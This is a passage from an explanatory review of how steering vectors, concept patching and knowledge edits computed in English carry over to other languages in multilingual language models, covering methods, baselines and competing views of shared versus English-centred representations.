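# Cross-lingual transfer of steering vectors and knowledge edits in multilingual language models

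## What it means for an intervention to carry over between languages

A multilingual language model uses a single set of internal numbers, its weights, for all its languages. Researchers can change its behaviour by editing some of the weights or by altering the signals that pass through the model while it runs. They usually compute the change from text in one language, most often English. Cross-lingual transfer is the effect of that change on the model's behaviour in other languages.

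*Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of Honkai, a video game series whose fourth title came out on 26 April 2023. A model trained before that date will answer that the series has three games. An engineer can edit the model in English so that it answers four. The edit carries over to Chinese if the model also answers four when asked the same question in Chinese. To test this, Wang and colleagues edited about a thousand facts of this kind. With ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one layer, a model with 7 billion weights gave the exact new answer to 97 per cent of the edited English questions, 88 per cent of English rewordings and just under 7 per cent of Chinese rewordings.

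That model is now old, but the gap also appears in a newer one. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B in English with a newer method, AlphaEdit. Afterwards the model rated the new answer above the old one for 97 per cent of facts in English, 90 per cent in German and 58 per cent in Chinese. (This is an easier test than producing the answer word for word.) In both experiments English is the source language, the language of the text used to make the change, and Chinese is a target language, one in which the changed model must then perform. Nearly all the evidence on such transfer comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with roughly 2 to 70 billion weights.

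### Inside the model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026), in *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, give the example of "abhorrence", which the Chinese model Qwen3 receives as "ab", "hor" and "rence". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 2 7B). No layer replaces the vector outright. Each one computes something from it and adds the result:

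hᵢ becomes hᵢ + fⱼ(h₁, …, hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the vector at the i-th token, and fⱼ is what layer j computes from that token and the ones before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Within each layer, a component called attention copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the current token's stream. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

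The additive design of the residual stream makes intervention easy. A researcher can add a vector halfway through the layers, and it is summed with the outputs of the earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

The same layers process English and Chinese, and no part of the model is set aside for either in advance. Any division of labour between languages develops during training, on text that is very unevenly divided between them. English made up 89.7 per cent of Llama 2's training data, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025). About 8 per cent was unidentified, mostly computer code, and all other human languages together made up about 2 per cent. English has a much smaller share of the web, at about 40 per cent of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, according to Takase and Honda's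 *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026).

Most developers don't publish a breakdown of their training data by language, so Takase and Honda estimated one by having each model write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and sorting these by language. For Llama 2, the estimate ranked the languages much as the published figures do, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. The popular open-weight models they tested all had a higher estimated share of English than the web does, including those designed to be multilingual. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives the usual reasons for favouring English: English web text is plentiful, varied and good, and developers want to protect performance in the language of most applications. Takase and Honda add that scores on translated maths and reasoning tests rise with total training effort, so a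 developer who cares about those scores gains little from collecting more Japanese text.

An intervention can seem to have failed to transfer when the model is just worse at the test task in the target language. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 79 per cent of a set of school maths problems in English and 60 per cent of the same problems in Chinese.

### Three kinds of intervention

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream, while the model runs, to push its output towards some topic, style or behaviour. The common recipe needs two contrasting sets of examples. Laurent and colleagues wanted to control sentiment, so they took words that human raters had scored as very pleasant and words that raters had scored as very unpleasant. They ran each word through the model, recorded its vector at a given layer, and averaged within each set to get two means,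 μ₊ and μ₋. The steering vector is the difference:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

To steer, they changed the stream at that layer each time the model was about to produce a token:

h becomes h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a minus sign in front of v pushes towards unpleasant text. (Laurent and colleagues in fact added only those coordinates of v that best separated the two sets of words, because in early trials the whole vector often produced gibberish.)

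Averaging over a large set of words removes most of what is specific to any single word, such as its own meaning and spelling. Subtracting one mean from the other then removes whatever the two sets have in common, including the language if both are in English. If language and content simply added up inside the model, a pleasant English word would be "pleasant + English" and an unpleasant one "unpleasant + English". The English part would cancel, and every language would give the same v. Real vectors partly match this. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, computed vectors for the same concepts from several languages and found them fairly similar, though part of the remaining difference depended on the language.

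Steering does not change a model's weights, so turning it off restores the original model. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) count this among steering's main advantages over fine-tuning, which changes the weights. They note that its weakness is that models represent many concepts in overlapping directions, so steering along one may disturb others.

Concept patching replaces a model's activations with ones copied from another run, whereas steering adds a vector to them. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) use one prompt that asks the model to translate "book" from German into Italian and another that asks it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copy the residual stream at some layer of the first run over the stream at the same layer of the second. Four answers are then possible. Chinese for "lemon"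 means that the patch had no effect, Italian for "lemon" means that it changed only the language, and Italian for "book" means that it changed both the language and the concept. Chinese for "book" is the interesting case, because it means that the patch changed the concept without changing the language.

A knowledge edit changes the model's answer to one factual question, usually by permanently altering the weights. The best-studied editors (ROME, its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, and AlphaEdit) treat a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. The layer receives a key, the vector that identifies a subject such as Honkai, and returns a value, a vector that helps produce the answer. The editor computes a value that would produce the new answer, then adjusts the weights so that the subject's key returns it. ROME makes this adjustment in one step with an explicit formula. Verma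 and colleagues also use the lookup-table model, but caution that it describes what these methods write and is not a full account of how models recall facts. The layer that an editor changes need not be where the model stored the fact.

Such an edit is cross-lingual because it is calculated from only the English question and answer, without any Chinese text. The model can give the new answer to the Chinese question only if the Chinese name for the subject produces a key close enough to the English one, and the value stored there also helps the model produce Chinese.

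### Measuring an edit

Wang and colleagues score an edit on four measures that most later work also uses. *Reliability* is success on the question used to make the edit, such as "How many Honkai games are there?" *Generality* is success on rewordings of that question. *Locality* means that the model still answers unrelated questions as it did before. *Portability* is success on questions that depend on the new fact without stating it, such as how many games there would be if the studio released one more. Portability is by far the hardest of the four. After ROME edits, the model in the opening example gave no exact answers to portability questions in either language.

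Wang and colleagues extend the definition to the cross-lingual case: the edited model should give the translated new answer to every translation of the question and its rewordings, and should leave everything else in the target language unchanged. They test generality, locality and portability in both languages, but reliability only in the language of the edit, so Chinese generality is their closest measure of whether an edit carries over to the same question in Chinese. Other researchers report reliability in both languages, and that difference alone may mean that figures from different papers aren't comparable.

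Whether an edit appears to carry over also depends on the scoring rule. Exact match requires the whole answer, while F1 gives credit for overlapping tokens and can make an edit that did nothing look partly successful. Plain fine-tuning on the English questions hardly changed the same model (under 1 per cent exact match on the edited questions), yet it scored 22 on F1 for the Chinese rewordings, compared with 27 for ROME.

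### A steering vector in two dimensions

A simplified example with two dimensions, far fewer than a real residual stream has, shows how a vector can carry over between languages and still have unwanted effects. The first number represents how much a text is about animals, and the second represents its language, positive for English and negative for German. Suppose the "animals" vector is (3, 1) when taken from English text and (3, −1) when taken from German text.

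Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle. To get it, multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate, add up the products, and divide by the two lengths, which here are both √10:

(3 × 3 + 1 × (−1)) / (√10 × √10) = 8/10 = 0.8

The vectors share the component (3, 0), which pushes towards animals. They differ only in the second coordinate, which is +1 for the English vector and −1 for the German one. We can add each vector, at three strengths, to the residual stream of a German prompt at (1, −2), which is a little about animals and clearly German.

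| Strength α | After the English vector | After the German vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, −1) | (4, −3) |
| 2 | (7, 0) | (7, −4) |
| 3 | (10, 1) | (10, −5) |

Both vectors produce the same gain in topic in every row, but they affect language differently. The English vector gradually moves the stream from German toward English, reaching the border at strength 2 and crossing it by strength 3. If the model needs a first coordinate of at least 5 before it writes about animals, then a strength of 1.5 gives (5.5, −0.5), which is on topic and still German. The English vector therefore works only within a limited range of strengths. The German vector doesn't push the stream across the border, though at high strength it also moves the stream far from where ordinary German text lies.

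A researcher can't infer any of this from a similarity of 0.8, which would be the same if the second coordinate stood for something harmless, or if the English vector were ten times as strong, at (30, 10). Real models also don't have labelled axes. But a researcher can compute how much of the English vector lies along the German one, which is 0.8 of its length, and how much lies at right angles to it, which is 0.6 of its length, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. So even when two vectors look closely aligned, a large part of one can lie outside the direction of the other.

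### Four questions and their controls

"The intervention transfers" can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own comparison.

| Question | What to compare with |
|---|---|
| Does the intervention work in its own language? | The unsteered or unedited model in the source language |
| Does it do anything in the target language? | The unsteered or unedited model in the target language; for a vector, also a random vector of the same length |
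| Does it do as well there as a native one? | A vector or edit computed from target-language text |
| Is the output still coherent, and in the right language? | The unsteered output for the same prompts; for an edit, the unedited model's answers to unrelated questions |

Unless researchers check that an intervention works in the source language, they can mistake a failed method for a failure of transfer. Verma and colleagues also tried MEMIT on Llama-3.1-8B, using a set of deliberately false replacement facts called CounterFact. After English edits, the model preferred the new answer for 1 per cent of the facts in Chinese, but for only 5 per cent in English, so there was hardly any effect to carry over.

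The comparison that editing papers most often leave implicit is with the unedited model, and it can completely change how a result should be read. *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026) edited 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B and counted how many tokens of each answer were correct. With the editor MEMIT, English edits scored 44 per cent on the Chinese questions, and Chinese edits scored 63 per cent. These scores alone don't show how much of the English edits' effect carried over, because the table has no row for the unedited model. It does have results for another editor, PMET, which seems barely to have worked, since its English edits scored only 20 per cent on English questions, compared with 75 per cent for MEMIT. On the Chinese questions, PMET scored 42 per cent after Chinese edits and 43 per cent after English ones. If the unedited model would score about the same, as seems likely, then it would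 get most of MEMIT's 44 per cent without any edit, and almost nothing carried over from English to Chinese, rather than the two thirds that comparing 44 with 63 would suggest.

For steering vectors, a random vector of the same length is a stricter baseline than the unsteered model. Adding any vector of a given size disturbs the model, and trying several layers and strengths and keeping the best result can make even a meaningless vector look useful. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a comparison with a random vector on maths questions in 12 languages, using steering vectors that each represent a language. All the vectors had the same length and went through the same selection of settings. The average score was 65.9 when each language was steered with its own vector, 63.6 with the vector of the nearest other language, 62.4 with a random vector, and 62.1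 with the vector of the most distant language. Compared with the random vector, the nearest language's vector improved the score by about one point, and the most distant language's vector did not improve it.

Verma and colleagues define a transfer penalty to compare an English edit with a native one. It uses the negative log-likelihood of the correct target-language answer, which falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability. The penalty is the fall after an edit in the target language minus the fall after an edit in English. If the unedited model gives the new Chinese answer a probability of 1 per cent, a Chinese edit raises this to 50 per cent, and an English edit raises it to 5 per cent, the falls are 3.9 and 1.6 and the penalty is 2.3. Both falls start from the same unedited model, so the starting point cancels out. The penalty would also be 2.3 if the probability had started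 at 5 per cent, the English edit had left it there, and the Chinese edit had still raised it to 50 per cent. The penalty therefore measures how far the English edit lags behind the Chinese one, while the fall of 1.6 shows whether the English edit had any effect.

A native intervention can also be an unreliable baseline, because it may itself work poorly. In the opening example, after ROME edits made in Chinese, the model answered only 40 per cent of the reworded Chinese questions exactly right. That figure deserves some caution, because the model unexpectedly did even worse on the edited questions themselves, at 20 per cent. A foreign intervention can also outperform the native one, as Schut and colleagues report for topic vectors built from English.

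Studies also differ in what they require of the steered output. Laurent and colleagues count a continuation as a success only if it has the right sentiment and is in the language of the prompt, and they use a separate automatic judge for each criterion. They treat text too incoherent to score as a separate outcome, "linguistic collapse", which they found mostly at high steering strengths. Schut and colleagues instead require that the target word appear and that the text not break down or stutter. They note that models sometimes answer in English whatever the language of the prompt, and they chose not to correct for this. Success rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable. This tendency to answer in English is also the reason to check the language of the unsteered output, since a switch that would have happened without the vector is not an effect of steering.

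The corresponding harm from edits is to the model's answers to unrelated questions. IKE, one of the methods Wang and colleagues compared, puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt instead of changing the weights. It scores far better than ROME on cross-lingual generality. After English edits with IKE, the model from the opening example gave the exact new answer to 70 per cent of the Chinese rewordings, but its exact-match score for locality on unrelated Chinese questions was 7 per cent.

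## Shared, English-centred or language-specific: what models represent and what that predicts

An intervention computed from English can work in Chinese only if the model's processing of the two languages overlaps somewhere. Schut and colleagues distinguish three views of what happens in the middle layers, where most researchers look for that overlap.

On the language-neutral view, "cat", "chat" and "Katze" all lead to the same internal representation, which belongs to no particular language. On the English-centred view, the model works in a space closest to English, whatever language it is reading or writing. (Strictly, this means closest to whichever language dominated training, which for most popular models is English.) On the separate-spaces view, the model works in a different space for each language. The views predict different results for an intervention used on German text:

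| View | Intervention computed from English | Intervention computed from German |
|---|---|---|
| Language-neutral | Works | Works about equally well |
| English-centred | Works | Works less well, because German examples are a less direct route to the space the model uses |
| Separate spaces | Has little effect | Works |

All three views are simplifications. The first and last layers have to handle the words of particular languages, so the dispute is about the middle layers. The language-neutral and English-centred views are also partly compatible, since all languages could share one space that lies closer to English words than to those of other languages.

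### The argument for transfer, premise by premise

The usual case for expecting an intervention to carry over has three premises:

1. *Sharing.* A concept has the same representation, or nearly the same one, in every language the model handles.
2. *Contact.* The intervention changes this shared representation.
3. *Use.* Later layers rely on the shared representation when they produce text in any of those languages.

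If all three hold, a change made in English also takes effect in Chinese. Researchers sometimes infer this from shared representations alone. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that two models represent grammar in much the same way across languages, and suggested that model edits and other interventions might therefore generalise from one language to the rest.

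That follows only if contact and use also hold. The English edit that gives the Honkai series a fourth game could fail to transfer to Chinese in three ways. If sharing fails, the series' Chinese name produces a different internal vector from its English name, so the edit isn't triggered. If contact fails, the model has a common representation of Honkai, but the edit is tied to something else, such as the English spelling. If use fails, the model represents the new number internally but computes its Chinese answer another way. In each case the model still answers "three", so a failed transfer doesn't reveal which premise was false.

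### Reading the middle layers with the logit lens

Much of the evidence for the English-centred view comes from a method called the logit lens. A model ends its computation by comparing the last token's vector, h, with a stored vector u for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and the scores determine the probabilities:

probability of token t = exp(uₜ · h) / (the sum of exp(uₛ · h) over all tokens s)

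Vectors in a middle layer have the same number of coordinates as those in the last layer, so a researcher can apply this final step to them too. The result is roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the lens on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. They chose prompts with one obvious next word in one unmistakable language. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. In two others, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. At every layer, they recorded the probability of the correct Chinese word and of its English equivalent.

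In translation and gap-filling, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then the English word rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, with 80 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70 during translation into Chinese, and Chinese dominated after that.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers hold concepts rather than English words, though the concepts lie closer to the English words for them than to the Chinese ones. They preferred this reading to the view that the model works out its answer in English and then translates it, because the lens responds only to the part of h that lines up with the vocabulary vectors. They measured how closely h lined up with those vectors, on a scale where 100 per cent is the degree to which the vocabulary vectors line up with one another. The figure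 was about 20 per cent until layer 70 and rose to about 30 per cent by the end. The middle layers therefore contain a good deal that the lens cannot detect, which may include context and the language the answer should be in.

The formula above also exaggerates differences between scores, so a model that leans moderately towards English can look as if it works entirely in English. Suppose a middle-layer vector gives "flower" a score of 8 and the Chinese word a score of 5. The vector points towards both words, but exp(8) is about 20 times exp(5), so the lens shows the English word as about 20 times more likely.

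Some of the lean towards English may also come from the vocabulary. The lens can only return tokens, and common English words are more likely than others to be single tokens. In the repetition task, Chinese rose as early as English, while for most other languages English still came first. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, compared with 55 per cent of the French words, 43 per cent of the German and 13 per cent of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker where a language has tokens of its own. A refinement called the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer, wouldn't help here because it is trained to match the model's final prediction. It would tend to turn an English intermediate state into the Chinese answer and so hide the detour.

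More basically, the lens gives only observational evidence about sharing. It shows which words a representation is close to, but it can't show that later layers use that closeness.

### From single words to running text

Schut and colleagues applied the lens to text that four newer models wrote freely. Each model wrote 720 sentences, starting from prompts with many possible continuations. For each word a model wrote, they used the lens to collect English words from the model's layers and had GPT-4o judge whether any was a translation or close synonym. If one was, they counted the written word as routed through English.

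In one example, when Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared in English in the middle layers, but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not. More generally, nouns and verbs often went through English, while prepositions and determiners seldom did in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B. For Mandarin text, the share of words routed through English was 71 per cent in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B. Gemma was also the most English-centred of the four models overall, and Aya the least.

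The difference most likely comes from training. Aya's developers built it for 23 languages, whereas Schut and colleagues list English as Gemma's only main training language. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models have less room for several sets of representations. Size can't fully explain the difference, though, because Aya has half as many weights as Llama-3.1-70B and still routes less through English.

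The percentages need careful interpretation because a single English match anywhere among the collected words is enough, and the lists contain many irrelevant words. The instructions to GPT-4o include a sample list for a Dutch word meaning "on which". It contains "hicks", "mild", "spiral" and "how", and "how" is accepted as a close synonym. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch, can't show whether the model is representing the English word or the Dutch one. The count also covers only English, so it doesn't show how often a French equivalent would appear while a model was writing Dutch.

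Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found a different result for Gemma 2 at the same size. They gave models multiple-choice questions in up to 122 languages and used the lens every four layers to compare the probability of each answer in the prompt's language with that of its English translation. English answers were more probable in the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and of the smallest Qwen 2.5. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, answers in the prompt's language were more probable from layer 22 onwards, and the larger Qwen models showed a similar trend.

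The two findings about Gemma can both be true, since an English word can appear at some layer even when the prompt's language has more probability overall. The multiple-choice format also biases the comparison towards the prompt's language, because the model has just read the possible answers in that language and not in English.

If larger models separate their languages more, transfer might get worse as models grow. Lim and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that in languages where a model leaned further from English, its answers usually agreed less with its answers in other languages. For Qwen 2.5, the correlation was −0.9 at all three sizes on a common-sense test in 10 languages. On a reading test in 122 languages, however, the correlation weakened from −0.4 in the smallest model to zero in the largest. Differences in how much training text each language has could also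 affect both the lean from English and the agreement between answers.

*Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) tested whether sticking to one internal language affects a model's performance. The researchers tried to disturb the internal language of Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and LLM-jp-3, a Japanese–English model, by putting long passages in various languages before each question. They then compared accuracy with a lens-based score for how much the internal language shifted between layers. On questions about geography and culture, the correlation ranged from −0.97 to 0.98 depending on the model and languages, so the score didn't consistently predict accuracy. But many of these correlations mean little, because each rests on five points and Qwen and Gemma got almost none of the Japanese and Chinese questions right in any condition. The passages also grew to fill the model's whole input, so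 length alone could have lowered accuracy.

### Tracing a fact and mixing two languages

Schut and colleagues also intervened on the models directly, using questions about capital cities. Their first method, causal tracing, asks where in the network a fact becomes available. It has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The capital of Canada is" and save its vectors.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Canada", so that it no longer answers "Ottawa".
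3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and measure how much of the probability of "Ottawa" comes back.

The vectors that restored the answer were in similar layers in every language. One group was at the tokens for the country, in the middle layers, and another came later, apparently where the model retrieves the capital.

This is only weak evidence for sharing, because two quite different vectors can have the same effect at the same depth. Similarly, two models trained separately on English and German might both recall capitals around their middle layers.

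The second experiment tests whether the vector for a fact splits into a shared part and a language part. If it does, then mixing the vector for the Dutch question with the one for the English question, in proportions α and 1 − α, should give:

α(Ottawa + Dutch) + (1 − α)(Ottawa + English) = Ottawa + α × Dutch + (1 − α) × English

The fact stays equally strong at every value of α, and only the language changes. In practice, accuracy on the mixtures generally lay between the model's accuracies in the two languages and did not collapse at the halfway point. The models also answered more readily in English than in the other language, which Schut and colleagues take as a sign of an English-centred space.

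This test goes further than tracing because the later layers have to use the mixed vector to produce an answer. But a model with separate representations for each language might also pass. If the Dutch and English vectors had nothing in common but each led to Ottawa, a mixture would still contain two components that each favour Ottawa, and the scoring accepted the city's name in either language. The test would be harder if the vectors came from several languages and the answer had to be in a different one.

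### Moving a concept from one language to another

Dumas and colleagues ran a test of this kind with concept patching. They took vectors from a prompt for translating "book" from German to Italian and copied them into a prompt for translating "lemon" from French to Chinese, hoping the model would output the Chinese word for "book".

Their first version, on Llama 2 7B, never gave that answer. They copied the vector at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts:

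| Layer of the copy | Typical answer | What the copy changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | The language |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian | The language and the concept |

The failure occurs because the last token's vector specifies the output language by about layer 12 but contains the concept only from about layer 16. Any copy late enough to include "book" therefore also includes "Italian".

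So they moved the patch earlier in the prompt, to the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced that token's vector at a chosen layer and every later layer, because the concept is carried to the end of the prompt over several layers. The model then assigned very high probability to the Chinese word for "book", as long as the patch began at layer 15 or earlier.

That still left two explanations. The model might have one concept of a book for all languages. Or it might have a German concept of a book, along with a way of translating German concepts into Chinese. To separate these, Dumas and colleagues took the vectors for "book" from prompts with five different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian) and patched in their average. If each vector is a common concept c plus a language part l, the average is:

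c + (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ + l₅)/5

Averaging the five languages' vectors keeps the concept they share at full strength. If their language-specific parts are equally long and unrelated to one another, the average of those parts is only 1/√5, or about 45 per cent, as long as a single one. If the five vectors had no common part, each would remain in the average at a fifth of its strength, and a mechanism for translating from German would receive a mixture of all five.

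Averaging vectors across languages worked better than using a vector from a single language. Averaging over different prompts with the same language pair brought no such gain, so the benefit came from combining languages and not just from averaging out noise. The cross-language average also worked better in other models, including Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B.

Translation requires separating meaning from language, so a translation prompt may encourage a model to do this. Dumas and colleagues therefore also patched averaged concepts into prompts that asked for a dictionary definition. They used a separate language model to score how similar the resulting definitions were to published ones. The definitions scored about as high as those the tested model wrote when given the word normally, or slightly higher.

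These results are the strongest evidence that languages share concept representations and that the model uses them, because the model has to work with a concept imported from another language. But they cover a narrow range of meanings. The definition experiment used simple, picturable words, and Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

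Patching also gives little evidence about whether a steering vector or knowledge edit will reach the concept it targets. Patching replaces the whole vector at a position, so it is very unlikely to miss the concept, whereas a steering vector or knowledge edit changes only part of the information there and may miss it.

### Changing one feature at a time

Brinkmann and colleagues made a much smaller change. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite each vector in the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

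x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each direction v is called a feature, b is a constant vector, and the number f measures how active a feature is. Most of these numbers are zero for any given token, which makes it easier to work out what a feature responds to. For example, one feature might be active on plural nouns.

They did this at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each of 23 languages, they also trained simple classifiers to recognise grammatical properties, such as past tense or feminine gender, from that layer's vectors, and identified the 32 features that most influenced each classifier. For the same property, up to half of these features were shared between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

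Next they removed features to see which ones the classifiers needed. Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages cut Llama-3-8B's average classifier accuracy to 61 per cent, close to chance. Removing just the most widely shared quarter of them cut it to 64 per cent, so the classifiers relied mostly on a small set of very general features.

A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so they also intervened while the models translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They picked one feature for each property and set it to a multiple of the highest value they had observed. A present-tense sentence might then come out in the past tense. Changing one feature was often enough to change the property, and usually left other grammatical properties as they were, but for some properties one feature often wasn't enough. The strength also needed tuning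 for each property and language, and extreme values could make a model repeat the same token endlessly.

Unlike the patching experiments, this one also tests contact, because it changes one component and leaves the rest of the vector in place. When the intervention works in several languages, all three premises hold for the property it targets. But the dictionaries may favour shared features, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained them mostly on English text, which contains few examples of anything specific to Turkish. They checked that the dictionaries could reconstruct text in other languages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. Schut and colleagues avoided ready-made sparse autoencoders partly because of this bias.

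Similar swaps work for meaning in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model uses many of the same features when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. Replacing its "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt makes the model give a synonym in the original prompt's language. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot", also taken from an English prompt, makes it give the opposite of "hot", again in the original prompt's language. Swapping the features that indicate the prompt's language changes the language of the answer but not its meaning.

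The synonym swap is computed from English but also works in French and Chinese. It takes effect at about the same strength in each language, roughly four times the features' natural activity. English still has a special place in this model. The shared features for "large" act more directly on the English word than on its French and Chinese equivalents, which depend more on language-specific features.

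### Does the shared space need English?

English was the main training language of most of the open-weight models above, so they can't show whether a shared space would have formed without it. To find out, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025, revised February 2026). The main ones have 12 layers and about 178 million weights, making them far smaller than the models in most transfer experiments. The researchers trained four models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. They trained another on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

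They broke each model's computation into features and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over five languages. A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 0.43 (log 2 / log 5) if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five. The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

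So a shared space can form without English, at least in small models. But as English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77 to 84 per cent. The shared space in the middle of the model also seems to need some depth, since it was missing from a set of four-layer models but appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, the largest model in the study.

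Harrasse and colleagues then asked why models with shared middle layers still do worse in some languages. When they trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German, most of the change in its features was in the last layers, which turn concepts into words of a particular language. The tokeniser also often broke Arabic words into small pieces, which the first few layers reassembled. An intervention in the middle layers could therefore change the right concept and still have little effect in a weak language, because the model processes that language poorly in its first or last layers.

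### Why the results disagree

Wendler et al., Dumas et al. and Brinkmann et al. all argue that models use concepts shared across languages. Schut et al., who argue instead that the representation space is centred on English, propose two main ways to reconcile these conclusions.

One possible explanation is the difference in tasks. A translation prompt has a single right answer, usually identified by its first token, whereas free writing allows many continuations and includes grammatical words that a vocabulary test doesn't cover. Even within fact recall, Fierro and colleagues found some stages common to all languages and others specific to one. But output length can't be the whole explanation, because the definitions that Dumas and colleagues obtained are also running text, and concepts averaged over several languages worked well there.

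The other proposal, from Brinkmann and colleagues, is that a model may encode a concept without using it. It may have several representations of the concept and rely on only one when it generates text. Their experiment gave hints of this, as some features that strongly affected a classifier had no comparable effect on the model's translations. This possibility is a good reason to doubt conclusions that rest on classifiers or the logit lens alone, but it applies less to patching results, because a model that answers with a patched-in concept must have used it.

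Model size might explain some of the disagreement, but the evidence on size conflicts. Lim and colleagues found that larger models drift towards the language of the prompt. But Claude 3.5 Haiku activates more shared features for a text and its translation than a smaller model does, especially when the two languages use different alphabets.

Much of the dispute also comes from conflating two properties. The logit lens measures how close a representation is to English words, while patching measures whether a representation from one language works in another. Llama 2 7B has both properties, since its middle-layer representations are close to English words under the lens, and Dumas and colleagues could move a concept from a German–Italian prompt into a French–Chinese one with no English in either. The important question for editing and steering is whether closeness to English gives interventions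 built in English an advantage. They would have none in a fully language-neutral space, so Schut and colleagues' finding that English steering vectors outperform those built in the target language is harder to reconcile with the language-neutral view than any logit lens result.

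## Whether steering vectors built from English work best

Schut and colleagues built a dataset called LLM-Insight to compare steering vectors for the same concepts in several languages. It covers 72 words, ranging from "cat", "bus" and "sleep" to "thermodynamics" and "gobbledygook". In each of five languages (English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin), every word has ten sentences that contain it and ten unfinished prompts. GPT-4o wrote the text, and native speakers reviewed and corrected it.

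The vectors were built from the sentences and tested on the prompts. The target word should be a plausible way to continue the prompt, but not the only one. For example, "She took a" works for "bus" because "walk" would fit just as well. "He went to the bank to withdraw" doesn't work for "money" because almost nothing else fits, so the model would probably produce the word without steering.

### Steering towards a word

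The researchers added two vectors to the residual stream. The first was a topic vector, built in the usual way by subtracting the average activations for one set of sentences from those for another. For "good", they subtracted the average for sentences containing "bad". For words with no natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", they used a general set of sentences instead. The second was a language vector, which pushes the model towards the intended output language. For Dutch output, this was the difference in activations between Dutch and English text.

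After trials on five held-out words, they multiplied topic vectors by 5 and language vectors by 10. They tried the topic vector at every fifth layer and the language vector at every second layer, and reported results for the best layers. They counted steering as a success if the target word appeared and the text did not collapse.

English vectors generally worked best in tests on four models (Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B), even when the prompt and the output were both in another language. They generally did better than vectors built from the output language, and they were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. On average, 20 to 40 per cent of layers allowed successful steering.

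Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that models choose content words in a space close to English, rather than a language-neutral one, and only later translate them into the output language.

### Other explanations for the English advantage

The result supports that view only if English vectors have no other advantage. They may, for example, be cleaner. Of the four models, only Aya has Dutch and Mandarin among its main training languages, and a model that has seen little Dutch may produce a poor vector from Dutch sentences even if it represents concepts independently of language. Tokenisation may add to the problem, since Mixtral splits the Mandarin target words into 3.5 tokens on average, compared with 1.3 for the English ones.

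Ten sentences per word is also a small sample, so each vector includes some noise from whatever else those sentences happen to be about. Suppose the English and Dutch vectors are both the same true vector v plus unrelated noise of length |n|. Their cosine similarity is then:

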